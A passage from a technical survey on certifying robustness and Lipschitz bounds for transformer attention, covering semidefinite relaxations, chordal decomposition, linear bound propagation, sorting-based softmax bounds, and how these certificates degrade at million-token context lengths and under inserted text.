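for each group, where $\gamma$ can have either sign. This has the symmetric form from above, with two numbers per group however large the group is.

The second number, $\gamma$, can make the bound much tighter. For example, a network that computes $x$ and $-x$, sorts them and adds the results always outputs zero, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. The certificate gives a bound of 2 with $\lambda$ alone, but exactly zero with $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=1$, because the $\gamma$ term accounts for the fact that sorting doesn't change the sum. Pauli and colleagues show that if the sorting of two numbers is instead rewritten as a small ReLU network, LipSDP gives a bound of $\sqrt2$ for the sorting step, although its true constant is 1.

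The same trick should work for softmax. Its weights always sum to one, so the changes $\delta_j$ of the weights in a row sum to zero, and a certificate can add any multiple $\gamma(\sum_j\delta_j)^2$ and remain valid. Suppose a row has two keys with fixed values 10 and 11. Using only softmax's Lipschitz constant of ½, the bound on the output's sensitivity to the scores is $\tfrac12\sqrt{10^2+11^2}\approx7.4$. But $10\,\delta_1+11\,\delta_2=\delta_2$ when the changes sum to zero, so the part common to both values does not affect the change in output. With a large enough $\gamma$, the bound comes as close as desired to the true worst case, 0.354. This requires only one extra number per row at any context length.

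### A particular prompt

A certificate for a particular text allows a small movement around each of $n$ different token vectors, so exchanging two tokens changes the set of permitted inputs. In Colla and Hendrickx's terms, every token is its own class, so the matrix inequality does not shrink.

Repeated tokens help a little if nothing marks their positions. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 400 distinct vectors. If each token variable has 64 coordinates, the largest block for these variables has 25,600 rows instead of 64,000, and factoring it takes about a sixteenth of the work. The number of scores falls from a million, one for each pair of tokens, to about 160,000, one for each kind of pair, which is still far too many for an SDP solver.

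One could try to restore the symmetry by certifying all reorderings of the text together. Attention is permutation equivariant, so it is equally sensitive at each reordering, and the true worst case stays the same. But a semidefinite certificate of this type uses only the tokens and the products of pairs of tokens. Averaged over all orders, these can be the same for very different sequences.

The tokens $1, 10, -10$ have a mean of 1/3 and a mean square of 67. The tokens $0$, $10.51$ and $-9.51$ have the same mean and, up to rounding, the same mean square, so the average product of two different tokens also matches. In the earlier example with all matrices equal to 1, the local Lipschitz constant is about 1.4 for the first sequence and about 67 for the second, where the token at zero has a tie among its scores. A certificate based on these averages alone gives both sequences the same bound,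 which must be at least about 67 even for the first. Constraints on products of three or more tokens could distinguish the sequences, but would make the matrix larger again.

### Position terms

Whether position information breaks the symmetry depends on where it enters. BERT and GPT-2 add learned position vectors before the first layer, so their attention formula contains no positions. A certificate for one unmasked layer over the whole ball therefore keeps its symmetry, but a certificate around a particular text loses it, because adding positions gives even two copies of the same word different vectors.

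Rotary position embedding, which many current language models use, rotates each query and each key by angles proportional to its position, so a score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. For example, suppose queries and keys have two coordinates and rotate by one radian per position. If a query and key both equal $(1,0)$ before rotation, their score before scaling is 0.54 for neighbors and $-0.42$ for tokens two positions apart. Exchanging tokens 2 and 3 therefore changes the attention output at token 1.

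But a certificate can avoid this problem because rotations don't change lengths. It can treat queries, keys and values as separate inputs, each in its own ball, as Newhouse and colleagues do for their length-free bound. The rotated queries and keys fill the same balls as the original ones and move by the same distances, so using them as the inputs removes the positions from the formula and makes all tokens interchangeable again. The disadvantage is that such a certificate doesn't require a token's query, key and value to come from the same vector, so it also covers combinations that no token can produce.

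Other models subtract from the score a penalty that grows with the distance between two positions, and no rotation of the inputs can remove it. Without a mask, the only reordering that preserves all the distances is reversing the whole sequence. This symmetry splits the matrix into two blocks of about half the size and reduces the work of factoring it to a quarter, but does not change how that work grows with $n$.

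### The causal mask and stacked layers

Under a causal mask, the first token can influence every output and the last token only its own, so no two positions have the same role when all the outputs count.

A single output still has some symmetry. The last position reads all the tokens before it, and without position terms their order makes no difference to its output. A second masked layer destroys this. Suppose both layers use uniform attention with identity values and no residual connection. With three tokens, the first layer produces $x_1$, $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and $(x_1+x_2+x_3)/3$. The last output of the second layer averages these three:

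$$0.611\,x_1+0.278\,x_2+0.111\,x_3 .$$

After one layer, all three tokens have a coefficient of 1/3. With 1,000 tokens and two layers, the first token's coefficient is about 7,500 times the last token's.

In their theory of very long masked sequences, Castin and colleagues represent order by giving each token an extra coordinate between 0 and 1 that records its position. Each token attends only to tokens whose extra coordinate is no larger than its own. Because this rule is the same for all tokens, the map is symmetric, but the inputs no longer are, since each token has a different fixed coordinate. An SDP would also need constraints to compare the coordinates, and after averaging over all orders it would retain little information about which token came first.

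### What remains for one query

The reduction works for the last query of a single causal layer without position terms, provided that all other tokens vary within the same set. The tokens then fall into two classes, the query's own token and the remaining keys. The query's token needs its own class because changing it changes every score.

In the relaxation of *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, each key of a GPT-2 head contributes 193 entries. The block for the averages would contain the constant 1, the 193 entries of the query's token and the 193 average entries of the other keys, so its side would be 387. The block for the differences among the keys would have a side of 193. Neither size would depend on the number of keys. With 5 keys, the unreduced matrix had a side of 966 and one solve took 22 seconds, so a reduced solve might well take less than 22 seconds at any context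 length.

The relaxation has no useful guarantee for this symmetric problem. Ataei's limit on the gap grows exponentially with the width of the score intervals. If every token can lie anywhere in a ball with $a=\|A\|R^2=10$, the scores range from $-10$ to 10 and the limit is about $10^{12}$ times half the range of the values, even though no two outputs can differ by more than the full range. The relaxation is accurate for small movements around a given text, but there the tokens are distinct and the symmetry is absent.

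If the query is fixed, the reduction isn't needed, because Ataei's exact method already finds the worst case for independently varying keys without an SDP.

### A smaller computation with the same bound

The reduced problem has the same optimum as the full one, so it can't give a smaller bound. The ball of permitted inputs includes the hub arrangement, with the hub in any of the $n$ positions. A valid certificate in the Frobenius norm must cover this arrangement, so the certified bound must be at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$ as long as the hub keeps half of the attention. This minimum is about 16 at 1,024 tokens and 500 at a million.

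A matrix that treats all tokens alike can still represent a hub. Suppose the hub is at $R$ and the other 99 tokens are at $-R$. Averaged over the 100 possible positions of the hub, every token has a mean of $-0.98R$ and a mean square of $R^2$, and the average product of two different tokens is $0.96R^2$. If all tokens were at $-0.98R$, the mean square would be only $0.9604R^2$. The excess shows that some token lies far from the others, though the averages no longer identify which one.

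With fixed weights, the growth is visible in a matrix of constant size. Suppose every output equals token 1, and tokens have one coordinate. There are two classes, the hub and the other $n-1$ tokens, and the inequality for the class averages is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho-n&0\\0&(n-1)\rho\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

The smallest solution is $\rho=n$, so this $2\times2$ problem certifies a bound of $\sqrt n$ at every context length $n$. The bound still grows with $n$, even though the amount of computation needed to find it no longer depends on $n$.

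Colla and Hendrickx find many cases where the answer is also independent of the number of agents $n$, so two agents are enough to compute it. This happens when the error is an average over agents and the starting conditions either apply to each agent separately or are averages themselves. In these cases, Colla and Hendrickx's change of variables removes $n$ from the problem.

A version of the attention certificate without $n$ in its coefficients would likewise give one bound for all lengths. In the Frobenius norm, that bound would have to be at least as large as the worst case at every length. If $a=10$ and $A$ has an eigenvalue whose absolute value equals the norm of $A$ and whose sign favors the hub, the bound would be at least about 110,000, even when applied to a text of 100 tokens. A certificate that gives the much smaller $\sqrt n$ bound therefore has to keep $n$ in its coefficients.

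With the max-token norm, neither the matrix size nor the bound grows with context length. The certificate treats one output separately from the rest, so it has two classes, like the worst-agent problem. The closed formula $\|V\|(1+2a)$ already gives a length-independent bound for this norm without an SDP. A reduced SDP could still improve on that bound for heads whose matrices rule out the formula's worst case, and the same small SDP would apply at every context length.

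## Certificates that avoid one large matrix

The moment relaxation puts all tokens in one matrix, which grows with every additional key. Other methods split this matrix into small ones, or replace it with intervals or linear bounds. The exact problem is already hard with two tokens, and none of these methods can change that.

### Why two tokens are already hard

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* proves NP-hardness by reduction from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. A known construction turns the graph into a matrix $Q$ for which the largest value of $u^\top Qu'$, over all vectors $u$ and $u'$ with entries $\pm1$, is four times the maximum cut.

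Ataei puts $u$ into the query token and $u'$ into the other token, and lets every entry range from $-1$ to 1. He chooses the head's matrices so that the other token has score $u^\top Qu'/T$, where $T$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $Q$, while the query's score with itself is 0. If the other token has value 1 and the query has value 0, the output is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-u^\top Qu'/T}} .$$

The output increases with the score, so the largest output determines the largest $u^\top Qu'$, which gives the maximum cut. For a larger graph, the two tokens have more coordinates, but their number stays the same.

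Approximating the worst case is also hard. If the score between the two tokens can vary over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2, then unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm always finds a bound that exceeds the true worst case by at most 1/200 of the output's range.

Both proofs require boxes because the corners encode the two groups of vertices. If the two tokens range over balls centered at zero instead, the largest score is the norm of $Q$ times the two radii, which is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls when there are more keys or when the values vary.

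### An exact answer when the query is fixed

If the query doesn't move, each score depends on only one token. The earlier test for word substitutions then also works for tokens that move continuously. The output can reach a threshold $\lambda$ exactly when

$$H(\lambda)=\sum_j \max\; e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)\;\ge\;0 ,$$

where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$, $h_j$ is the component of its value in the chosen direction, and each maximum ranges over the permitted positions of that token alone. $H$ falls as $\lambda$ rises, so the worst case is the one point where it crosses zero, and bisection finds it.

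For example, let one key have score $t/2$ and value $1-2t$, with $t$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and let a second key have score 0 and value 0. At $\lambda=1$, the first key's largest term is 0.78 and the second key's is $-1$. Their sum is negative, so the output can't reach 1. At $\lambda=0.5$, the terms are 1.17 and $-0.5$, so the output can reach 0.5. The terms sum to zero at $\lambda\approx0.876$, which is therefore the largest possible output.

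A token's score $s_j$ and value $h_j$ are both linear functions of the token, so when the token ranges over a ball, the possible pairs $(s_j,h_j)$ fill an ellipse. Maximizing over this ellipse requires at most finding the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial, whatever the token's dimension.

Running time grows linearly with the number of keys. In dimension eight, Ataei's solver took 0.11 seconds for ten keys and 115 seconds for ten thousand. If that trend continued, a million keys would take a little over three hours. For the GPT-2 heads in his tests, the median solve time was 0.13 seconds.

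If the query can change, the maxima can no longer be taken separately, because changing the query changes every score at once. Solving the problem for each query on a grid is impractical, since a GPT-2 query has 64 coordinates and ten grid points per coordinate make $10^{64}$ queries. Even when an attacker can't change the last token, the query is fixed only in the first layer. In later layers, the vector at the last position contains information from the other tokens, so it changes when they do.

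### Splitting along a chain of layers

For feed-forward networks, the large matrix inequality of LipSDP can be split without any loss. Take two ReLUs in a row, $\varphi(\varphi(x))$, and set both multipliers and $\rho$ to 1. The matrix of the certificate is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

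The corner entry is zero because the input affects the second ReLU only through the first. This zero makes it possible to split the middle entry, 2, between two $2\times2$ blocks that are each positive semidefinite.

The general rule uses a graph with one node for each row of the matrix and an edge for each off-diagonal entry that may be nonzero. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that aren't adjacent in the cycle. If the graph is chordal, the matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller positive semidefinite matrices, one for each maximal clique (a group of nodes that are all connected to each other and that no other node can join). *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that LipSDP has this structure. If every neuron has its own multiplier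 and there are no multipliers for pairs, the cliques are pairs of consecutive layers. The split program gives the same bound as LipSDP and was much faster on random networks with up to 50 layers, especially beyond 20 layers.

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, reach the same split by treating the layers as time steps of a dynamical system. They give each layer boundary $k$ a matrix $X_k$ that defines a weighted size $\delta^\top X_k\delta$ for a change $\delta$ at that point, and require that no layer increase this size. For a layer with weight matrix $W$ and a diagonal matrix of multipliers $\Lambda$, the condition is

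$$\begin{pmatrix}X_{k-1}&-W^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda W&2\Lambda-X_k\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

The sizes start at $\rho\,|\delta|^2$ for the input and end at $|\delta|^2$ for the output, so together the conditions prove the bound $\sqrt\rho$.

The matrices $X_k$ are additional unknowns, so the smallest blocks are not always the fastest. Pauli and colleagues found the single large inequality faster for networks up to about eight layers deep. For a network with 32 layers, groups of four layers were fastest with 32 neurons per layer, and groups of eight were fastest with 64. Their method also covers convolutions, pooling and residual connections, but they give no inequality for attention.

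### Splitting attention key by key

In the moment relaxation, the unknown is the matrix itself, and the dual form of the same theorem applies. Entries that appear in neither the constraints nor the objective can be left blank. If the remaining pattern is chordal and every fully specified block is positive semidefinite, some choice of values for the blanks makes the whole matrix positive semidefinite.

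A single output needs only the products of the query with each key and of each key's weight with that key's own movement. Ataei therefore proposes one small matrix per key, with rows for the constant 1, the query, the key and the key's weight. If the head reads a token through $d'$ numbers, the side is at most

$$2d'+2 ,$$

or 386 for GPT-2, where $d'=192$. At 1,024 keys, one triangle of each of these matrices takes 0.6 GB in total, compared with 156 GB for the single matrix, and factoring them takes about 130,000 times fewer operations. The total size grows linearly with the number of keys.

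The bound on the gap, which shrinks with the square of the radius, still holds because its proof uses only these blocks. But this version of the relaxation is weaker than the original, and Ataei did not measure by how much. The completion theorem implies that splitting by itself loses nothing, so any loss must come from the constraints that the small matrices cannot express. These are the products of $\sum_j p_j=1$ with the other unknowns, and the condition that the product of two weights is never negative.

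It should be possible to keep these constraints by using larger blocks. The constraints link every weight to every token, so each block must contain all $n$ weights, and its side rises to $n+385$ for GPT-2. At 1,024 keys there would be 1,023 blocks of side 1,409. Factoring them would take about 2,700 times fewer operations than factoring the single matrix, and the optimum would be the same as that of the full relaxation. However, all blocks would share 1,217 rows, and a solver would have to keep the shared entries equal. These figures are calculated, and the method is untested.

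Certifying all outputs together leaves no blanks, because every token is a query for its own output and a key for the others, so the product of any two tokens appears in some score. A causal mask doesn't help, because the later token of each pair still attends to the earlier one. The graph of tokens is therefore a single clique. A new token in self-attention interacts with all $n$ existing tokens, whereas a new layer in a feed-forward network adds one block that interacts only with its neighbors.

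One can still certify each output separately. This doesn't loosen the bound in the max-token norm, since the largest movement of any output is the maximum of the separate worst cases. In the Frobenius norm, the certificate has to add up those worst cases, which may overestimate the total movement because different outputs may reach their worst cases at different inputs.

### Sorting instead of semidefinite programming

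Some methods need no matrix inequality. They compute an interval for each score, then find the largest output these intervals allow, with each value fixed at its largest possible component in the chosen direction. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this maximization exactly.

Suppose all scores but one are fixed, and let $y$ be the exponential of the remaining score. The output then has the form $(hy+A)/(y+D)$, where $h$ is that key's value and $A$ and $D$ depend only on the other keys. This function only rises or only falls in $y$, so the output is largest when the score is at one end of its interval. For $n$ keys, that leaves $2^n$ combinations of endpoints. At the maximum, keys with values above the output have their highest scores, and keys with values below it have their lowest. The $m$ keys with the largest values therefore take their highest scores, for some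 $m$, and the rest take their lowest, which leaves $n+1$ candidates.

For instance, three keys might have values 2, 1 and 0 and scores between $-0.1$ and 0.1. Setting the first key's score to 0.1 and the others to $-0.1$ gives an output of 1.069. Raising the first two scores to 0.1 gives 1.064, and raising none or all gives 1, so the maximum is 1.069. After sorting the keys by value, one pass with running sums evaluates all candidates, so the whole calculation takes time of order $n\log n$.

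Ataei's greedy certificate uses the same information but limits the weights directly. It keeps each weight within an interval and limits the total change in the weights from their values at the midpoint scores to $\Delta/2$, where $\Delta$ is the width of the widest score interval. The greedy method moves weight from the keys with the lowest values to those with the highest until it reaches a limit. In the example, it gives 1.089.

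For a million keys, this took 1.4 seconds once the score intervals and the largest values were known. Computing the score intervals can take far longer. At 0.1 seconds per key, Ataei's small semidefinite programs would take 28 hours. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives intervals almost instantly, but in GPT-2 the semidefinite programs' intervals were narrower by a median factor of 3.3.

The greedy certificate's gap is at most $\Delta B$, where $B$ is again half the range of the values, and this limit doesn't contain the number of keys. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no valid bound based only on the score intervals and the fixed values can be smaller than theirs. Their bound is therefore never looser than the greedy one, so its gap is also at most $\Delta B$.

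If one key is certain to have the highest score, a second guarantee applies, and this one does depend on length. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest possible lead of that key's score over any other. The greedy gap is then at most

$$\frac{4(n-1)e^{-\gamma}}{1+(n-1)e^{-\gamma}}\,B .$$

With $B=1$, a lead of 12.9 keeps this below 0.01 for 1,000 keys, and a lead of 19.8 is enough for a million. Trained heads rarely have such a lead under perturbation. Ataei could certify a dominant key in only 2 of 6,480 GPT-2 cases.

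### What the intervals leave out

Both sorting methods allow a token to have its best score and its best value at once, even if no single position of the token gives both. In the example with a fixed query, the first key had score $t/2$ and value $1-2t$. Its value is largest, at 2, when $t=-0.5$, but its score is lowest there and its weight is 0.438, so the output is 0.876. The intervals combine the value 2 with the highest possible weight, 0.562, which gives 1.124.

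No valid bound based on these intervals alone can be tighter than 1.124. If the score and the value depended on two separate coordinates of the token, the intervals would be the same and 1.124 would be the true worst case. A bound that uses only the intervals must hold in both cases.

The resulting error shrinks only in proportion to the radius. The output's range shrinks at the same rate, so the relative gap stays roughly constant however small the perturbation is. Intervals also ignore that scores can depend on each other because the same query enters all of them.

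### Linear bounds and zonotopes

Linear bound propagation keeps some of these connections. It bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions that are valid as long as the operation's input stays within a known interval. Substituting these functions into each other from the output back to the input gives a single linear bound for the whole network. CROWN is a widely used method of this type, and $\alpha$-CROWN also optimizes the slopes of the linear functions.

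A zonotope describes all possible values of a vector as a center plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by an unknown number between $-1$ and 1. Linear layers map one zonotope exactly to another, and every nonlinear operation adds new unknowns to cover its approximation error. Shi, Zhang and colleagues extended linear bound propagation to transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues built a verifier on zonotopes in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021).

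On the GPT-2 heads of the previous experiments, Ataei compared CROWN with his own certificates. The table gives median relative gaps at 5 keys with a varying query:

| Permitted change | Greedy certificate | CROWN | $\alpha$-CROWN | Moment relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.205 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.0093 |
| 0.2% | 0.213 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 0.233 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 0.269 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

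CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case, less than a thousandth of the time the moment relaxation took. Of the fast methods, CROWN is better for the smallest changes, and the greedy certificate is better for changes of 0.5% or more. Increasing $\alpha$-CROWN's optimization from 20 to 500 iterations changed the median ratio of its gap to the moment relaxation's gap by less than 0.1%, so more optimization would not have helped much.

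Ataei attributes the looseness to treating operations one at a time. Suppose a calculation adds the squares of $n$ numbers that form a vector of Euclidean length at most $r$. The true maximum of the sum is $r^2$. But each number alone can be anywhere from $-r$ to $r$, so a straight line that bounds its square from above must be at least $r^2$ at both ends of that interval, and therefore also at zero. Adding the $n$ lines gives an upper bound of at least $nr^2$, whatever their slopes.

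This matters for length because attention contains similar terms. If a movement $x_j$ of token $j$ changes both its score and its value, the output contains a term proportional to $p_jx_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the token's weight. For tokens with one coordinate and a shared Frobenius budget $r$, the sum of these terms is at most $r^2$ times the largest weight, while separate lines give a bound of $r^2$. That bound is too large by a factor of $n$ for uniform attention, but by a factor of almost 1 for a hub. If every token has its own budget $r$, the true maximum is also $r^2$, so the bound is exact.

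When each token has many coordinates, an excess remains even if only one token moves. For the variance calculation inside GPT-2's LayerNorm, the excess is a factor of 767. Ataei also examined what remains of a GPT-2 block's response after subtracting its linear approximation. For one moving token, his formula predicted that methods of this type would overestimate this remainder by a median factor of 140. At the two smaller radii he tested, CROWN's actual bound was 1.3 to 2.3 times larger than the formula predicted.

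### How time, memory and looseness depend on length

For a whole transformer, storage can become the limit even without semidefinite programming. From the second layer on, every token can depend on every input token, so a linear bound on one score has up to $nd$ coefficients. A head has $n^2$ scores, which makes $n^3d$ coefficients if all tokens may move. If only one token may move, $n^2d$ are enough. For $d=768$ and eight bytes per coefficient, one set of bounds for one head takes:

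| Tokens | One token moves | All tokens move |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.1 GB | 13 GB |
| 1,024 | 6.4 GB | 6.6 TB |

A verifier can process the scores in portions, which saves memory but not arithmetic. Zonotopes also grow large if every score adds its own unknown, because each of the $nd$ output coordinates then needs up to $n^2$ coefficients per head. Merging unknowns reduces the number of coefficients but loses some information about how the coordinates depend on each other.

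The sorting step takes little computation by comparison, and it can replace CROWN's own treatment of the softmax. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this combination on small image classifiers with one attention layer that tell handwritten zeros from ones. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03, the combination certified 77.8% of correctly classified images with 16 tokens per image, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With 49 tokens, it certified 92.5%, compared with 46.5%. The share was higher with more tokens, though the two models also used different patch sizes. With all ten digits, 16 tokens and changes of up to 0.02, the combination certified only 12.9%, compared with 3.3% for CROWN.

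They also varied the number of keys in artificial attention problems, with 600 trials for each length. The margin in the table is the mean margin that remained after the best attack they found. The gap is the difference between this margin and the mean certified one:

| Keys | Certified | Margin under attack | Gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.0% | 0.254 | 0.456 | 0.03 s |
| 16 | 0.7% | 0.093 | 0.521 | 0.03 s |
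| 64 | 0% | 0.031 | 0.541 | 0.11 s |
| 128 | 0% | 0.011 | 0.543 | 0.08 s |

The certified share falls to zero mainly because the margin under attack shrinks. From 4 to 128 keys, that margin falls by 0.243, while the gap grows by 0.087. At 128 keys, even an exact method would have had almost no margin left to certify. An older method that bounds the softmax with convex functions had a gap of 0.525 at 4 keys and 0.677 at 128, and its time rose from 0.11 to 2.0 seconds.

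## What the growth means for long-context models

As of late 2026, leading models accept about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that figure for all four of the company's current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Google's *Gemini models* lists an input limit of 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) tokens for the older Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The newer Gemini 4 Neon takes up to a million tokens of input and output combined, according to the model card cited in NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. Even Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, has a million-token window, according to a company post in ETV Bharat's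 *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

The certificates computed so far mostly cover much shorter inputs than long-context models take. Ataei solved the moment relaxation for at most 13 keys of a single GPT-2 head. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's image classifiers had one attention layer and took at most 49 tokens. The greedy certificate covered a million keys, but only for one head whose score intervals were already known. Closed formulas apply at any length, but the problem is how small the certified radius becomes.

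### From 128 tokens to a million

Take the one-layer example from the section on norms, where a classifier reads one output position and has a margin of 3, with $\|V\|=1$ and $a=10$. The Frobenius bound is $21\sqrt n$, the max-token bound is 21, and the certified radius is $3/\sqrt2$ divided by the bound. The table starts at 128 tokens, the longest of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's artificial attention problems:

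| Tokens | Frobenius bound | Certified total radius | Per-token radius from it | Per-token radius from the max-token bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 238 | 0.0089 | 0.00079 | 0.101 |
| 8,192 | 1,901 | 0.0011 | 0.000012 | 0.101 |
| 1,048,576 | 21,504 | 0.000099 | 0.000000096 | 0.101 |

The context length grows 8,192-fold from the first row to the last, and the total radius shrinks by the square root of that, about 90-fold. If every token may move, the total radius is also spread across all the tokens, which reduces the per-token radius by another factor of about 90, for an 8,192-fold reduction overall.

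The last per-token radius is too small to cover even rounding errors. Storing a token of length 27.7 in 32-bit numbers can move it by about $1.7\times10^{-6}$, which is 17 times the radius certified at a million tokens. The max-token radius of 0.101 would cover even 16-bit half precision, which moves such a token by at most about 0.014. (This counts only the rounding of the token vectors, not of the calculations inside the layer.)

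This classifier reads only one output, so the whole loss is avoidable. No single token's change can exceed the total change, so the max-token bound also certifies a total radius of 0.101 at every length.

The example assumes that the margin stays at 3, but a longer context can reduce it. Suppose the answer depends on one token whose score is 5 above all the others. That token receives 54% of the attention with 128 tokens and 0.014% with 1,048,576. If the margin is proportional to that weight, it falls about 3,800-fold, and the certified radius falls with it, whichever norm the certificate uses.

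### Sharper scores for longer inputs

Scaling the scores with $\log n$, as Chiang and Cholak did, prevents this decline. From 128 to 1,048,576 tokens, $\log n$ grows by a factor of 20/7, or about 2.9. This raises the relevant token's lead from 5 to 14.3 and gives it 60% of the attention instead of 0.014%.

But the scaling also raises $a$ from 10 to 28.6, which increases the max-token bound from 21 to 58 and reduces the certified radius from 0.101 to 0.036. This is worthwhile if the margin would otherwise have fallen 3,800-fold. In the Frobenius norm, the effect of the larger scores multiplies the $\sqrt n$ factor, so the total radius shrinks about 250-fold instead of 90-fold.

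Scaling also removes the point at which the Frobenius growth levels off. The growth levels off because a token can receive at most $e^{2a}$ total attention. If $a=c\ln n$, this limit becomes $n^{2c}$. When $c$ is above ½, the limit is larger than $n$ and no longer restricts the total. In the example, $c$ is about 2.

A narrower kind of scaling avoids most of these drawbacks. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) studies idealized transformers with unlimited context. In one version, the most recent tokens get a score bonus $\varphi\log n$, where $\varphi$ depends only on how far back a token is, and the other score terms are unchanged. Without such a bonus, the influence of any fixed number of recent tokens would shrink to zero as the text grows. This would rule out useful mechanisms such as the induction head, which finds an earlier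 occurrence of the current token and copies what came next.

The bonus multiplies the exponential of a recent token's score by $n^\varphi$, while the exponentials of all the other tokens add up to something of order $n$. As $n$ grows, the recent token's share of attention shrinks toward zero if $\varphi<1$, stays roughly constant if $\varphi=1$, and approaches one if $\varphi>1$. The bonus doesn't depend on what the tokens contain, so it cancels when comparing scores before and after a perturbation, and the max-token bound stays at 21. However, the bonus keeps attention sharp only for nearby text and doesn't help the model attend to a relevant sentence half a million tokens back.

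Izzo and colleagues also analyze a version that multiplies every score by $\log n$ and rounds small numbers to zero. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap between two different unscaled scores. The exponential of any lower score is then at most $n^{-\gamma}$ times that of the top score. With a rounding threshold of $2^{-p}$, all lower-scoring tokens vanish once

$$n\ge 2^{p/\gamma},$$

which for $p=20$ and $\gamma=1$ is exactly 1,048,576 tokens. From then on, each position averages only the tokens with the highest score.

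That is harmless in that analysis, where tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, but if tokens could move continuously, it would leave attention without a Lipschitz constant. Suppose one token leads a million others by slightly less than 1. Each of the others contributes slightly more than $2^{-20}$, so together they receive about half the attention. If the lead grows to 1, they all round to zero, and the leader's share jumps from about half the attention to all of it. Real number formats represent much smaller values than $2^{-20}$, so this particular jump occurs only in the idealized model. The example still shows that a certificate proved for exact arithmetic may need an extra allowance for rounding when a million tiny terms matter.

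### Inserted and deleted text

An attacker who adds a sentence to a document changes $n$ itself, and a Lipschitz bound at fixed $n$ doesn't cover that.

Suppose a new token $z$ is inserted into the input of a single layer without position terms. If $z$ receives the weight $w$ at some position, the old weights there are multiplied by $1-w$, and the output changes from $y$ to $(1-w)y+wVz$, a distance of $w\,|Vz-y|$. In the first section's example, the tokens were $0, 1, -1$ and the second output was 0.575. Adding a fourth token at 2 gives that token a weight of 0.644 at the second position, so the output rises by $0.644\times(2-0.575)\approx0.92$. Deleting the token reverses the change.

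With bounded scores, the weight of an inserted token is at most

$$w\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-2a}},$$

and the output moves by at most $2R\,\|V\|\,w$. For $a=1$, $\|V\|=1$ and 1,000 tokens, that is $0.015R$. The length-free bound for distributions of tokens also covers insertions, but in this case it gives only $1.9R$ for the root-mean-square movement, which is almost as large as the diameter of the ball. The direct calculation is much better, but it can't help when the scores are large. For $a=10$, one inserted token can take 99.8% of the attention even in a context of 1,048,576 tokens.

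Several layers need both kinds of bound. In each layer the inserted token is an extra key, and the other tokens have already moved because of it in the layers below. If they have moved by at most $\delta$, then after one more layer with a residual connection and $\|V\|=1$ they have moved by at most

$$(2+2a)\,\delta+2Rw .$$

Ignoring normalization and feed-forward layers, with $a=1$ and a million tokens, the bound is $0.02R$ after six layers. After twelve layers it is $79R$, which is too large to be useful. The insertion's direct effect is tiny at this length, but each layer multiplies the bound by 4.

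Position information makes insertions harder to certify. With learned position vectors, every token after the insertion gets the vector of the next position, so inserting a word near the start of the text can change the vectors of almost a million tokens at once. The max-token bound can handle this if neighboring position vectors are close together. With rotary embedding, an insertion adds one step to the distance between tokens on opposite sides of it and leaves all other distances unchanged. In the earlier rotary example, one step was enough to make a positive score negative.

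Long contexts may also contain more text that an attacker can write, such as web pages or documents that the model retrieves. If the attacker controls $k$ of the $n$ tokens, those tokens receive at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{n-k}{k}\,e^{-2a}}$$

of any position's attention. This depends only on the attacker's share of the text. For $a=1$, one token in a million gets at most 0.0007%, but a tenth of a billion-token archive and a tenth of a short email carry the same risk. If the attacker's share of the context stays constant, a longer context offers no protection at all.

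### Inputs of varying length from a fixed source

Some results suggest that length is less of a problem than these worst cases imply. Alokhina and Li (2025), in *From Small to Large*, consider inputs whose tokens come independently from one fixed source, such as random points on the surface of a three-dimensional object. As $n$ grows, the transformer's output approaches the output for the complete surface. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected error shrinks at least as fast as

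$$n^{-1/(D+2)}+n^{-\rho},$$

where $D$ is the dimension of the source (2 for a surface) and $\rho$ measures how quickly the position information settles down as tokens are added.

One experiment compared samples of 2,800 to 5,000 points from a model of a person with a 10,000-point version. For each sample, a transformer with one attention layer was trained to make the two outputs differ as much as possible. The error shrank roughly as $n^{-0.29}$, where $n$ is the sample size, slightly faster than the predicted $n^{-0.25}$. So two long samples from the same source give similar outputs even if their lengths differ, which no Lipschitz bound at fixed $n$ can show.

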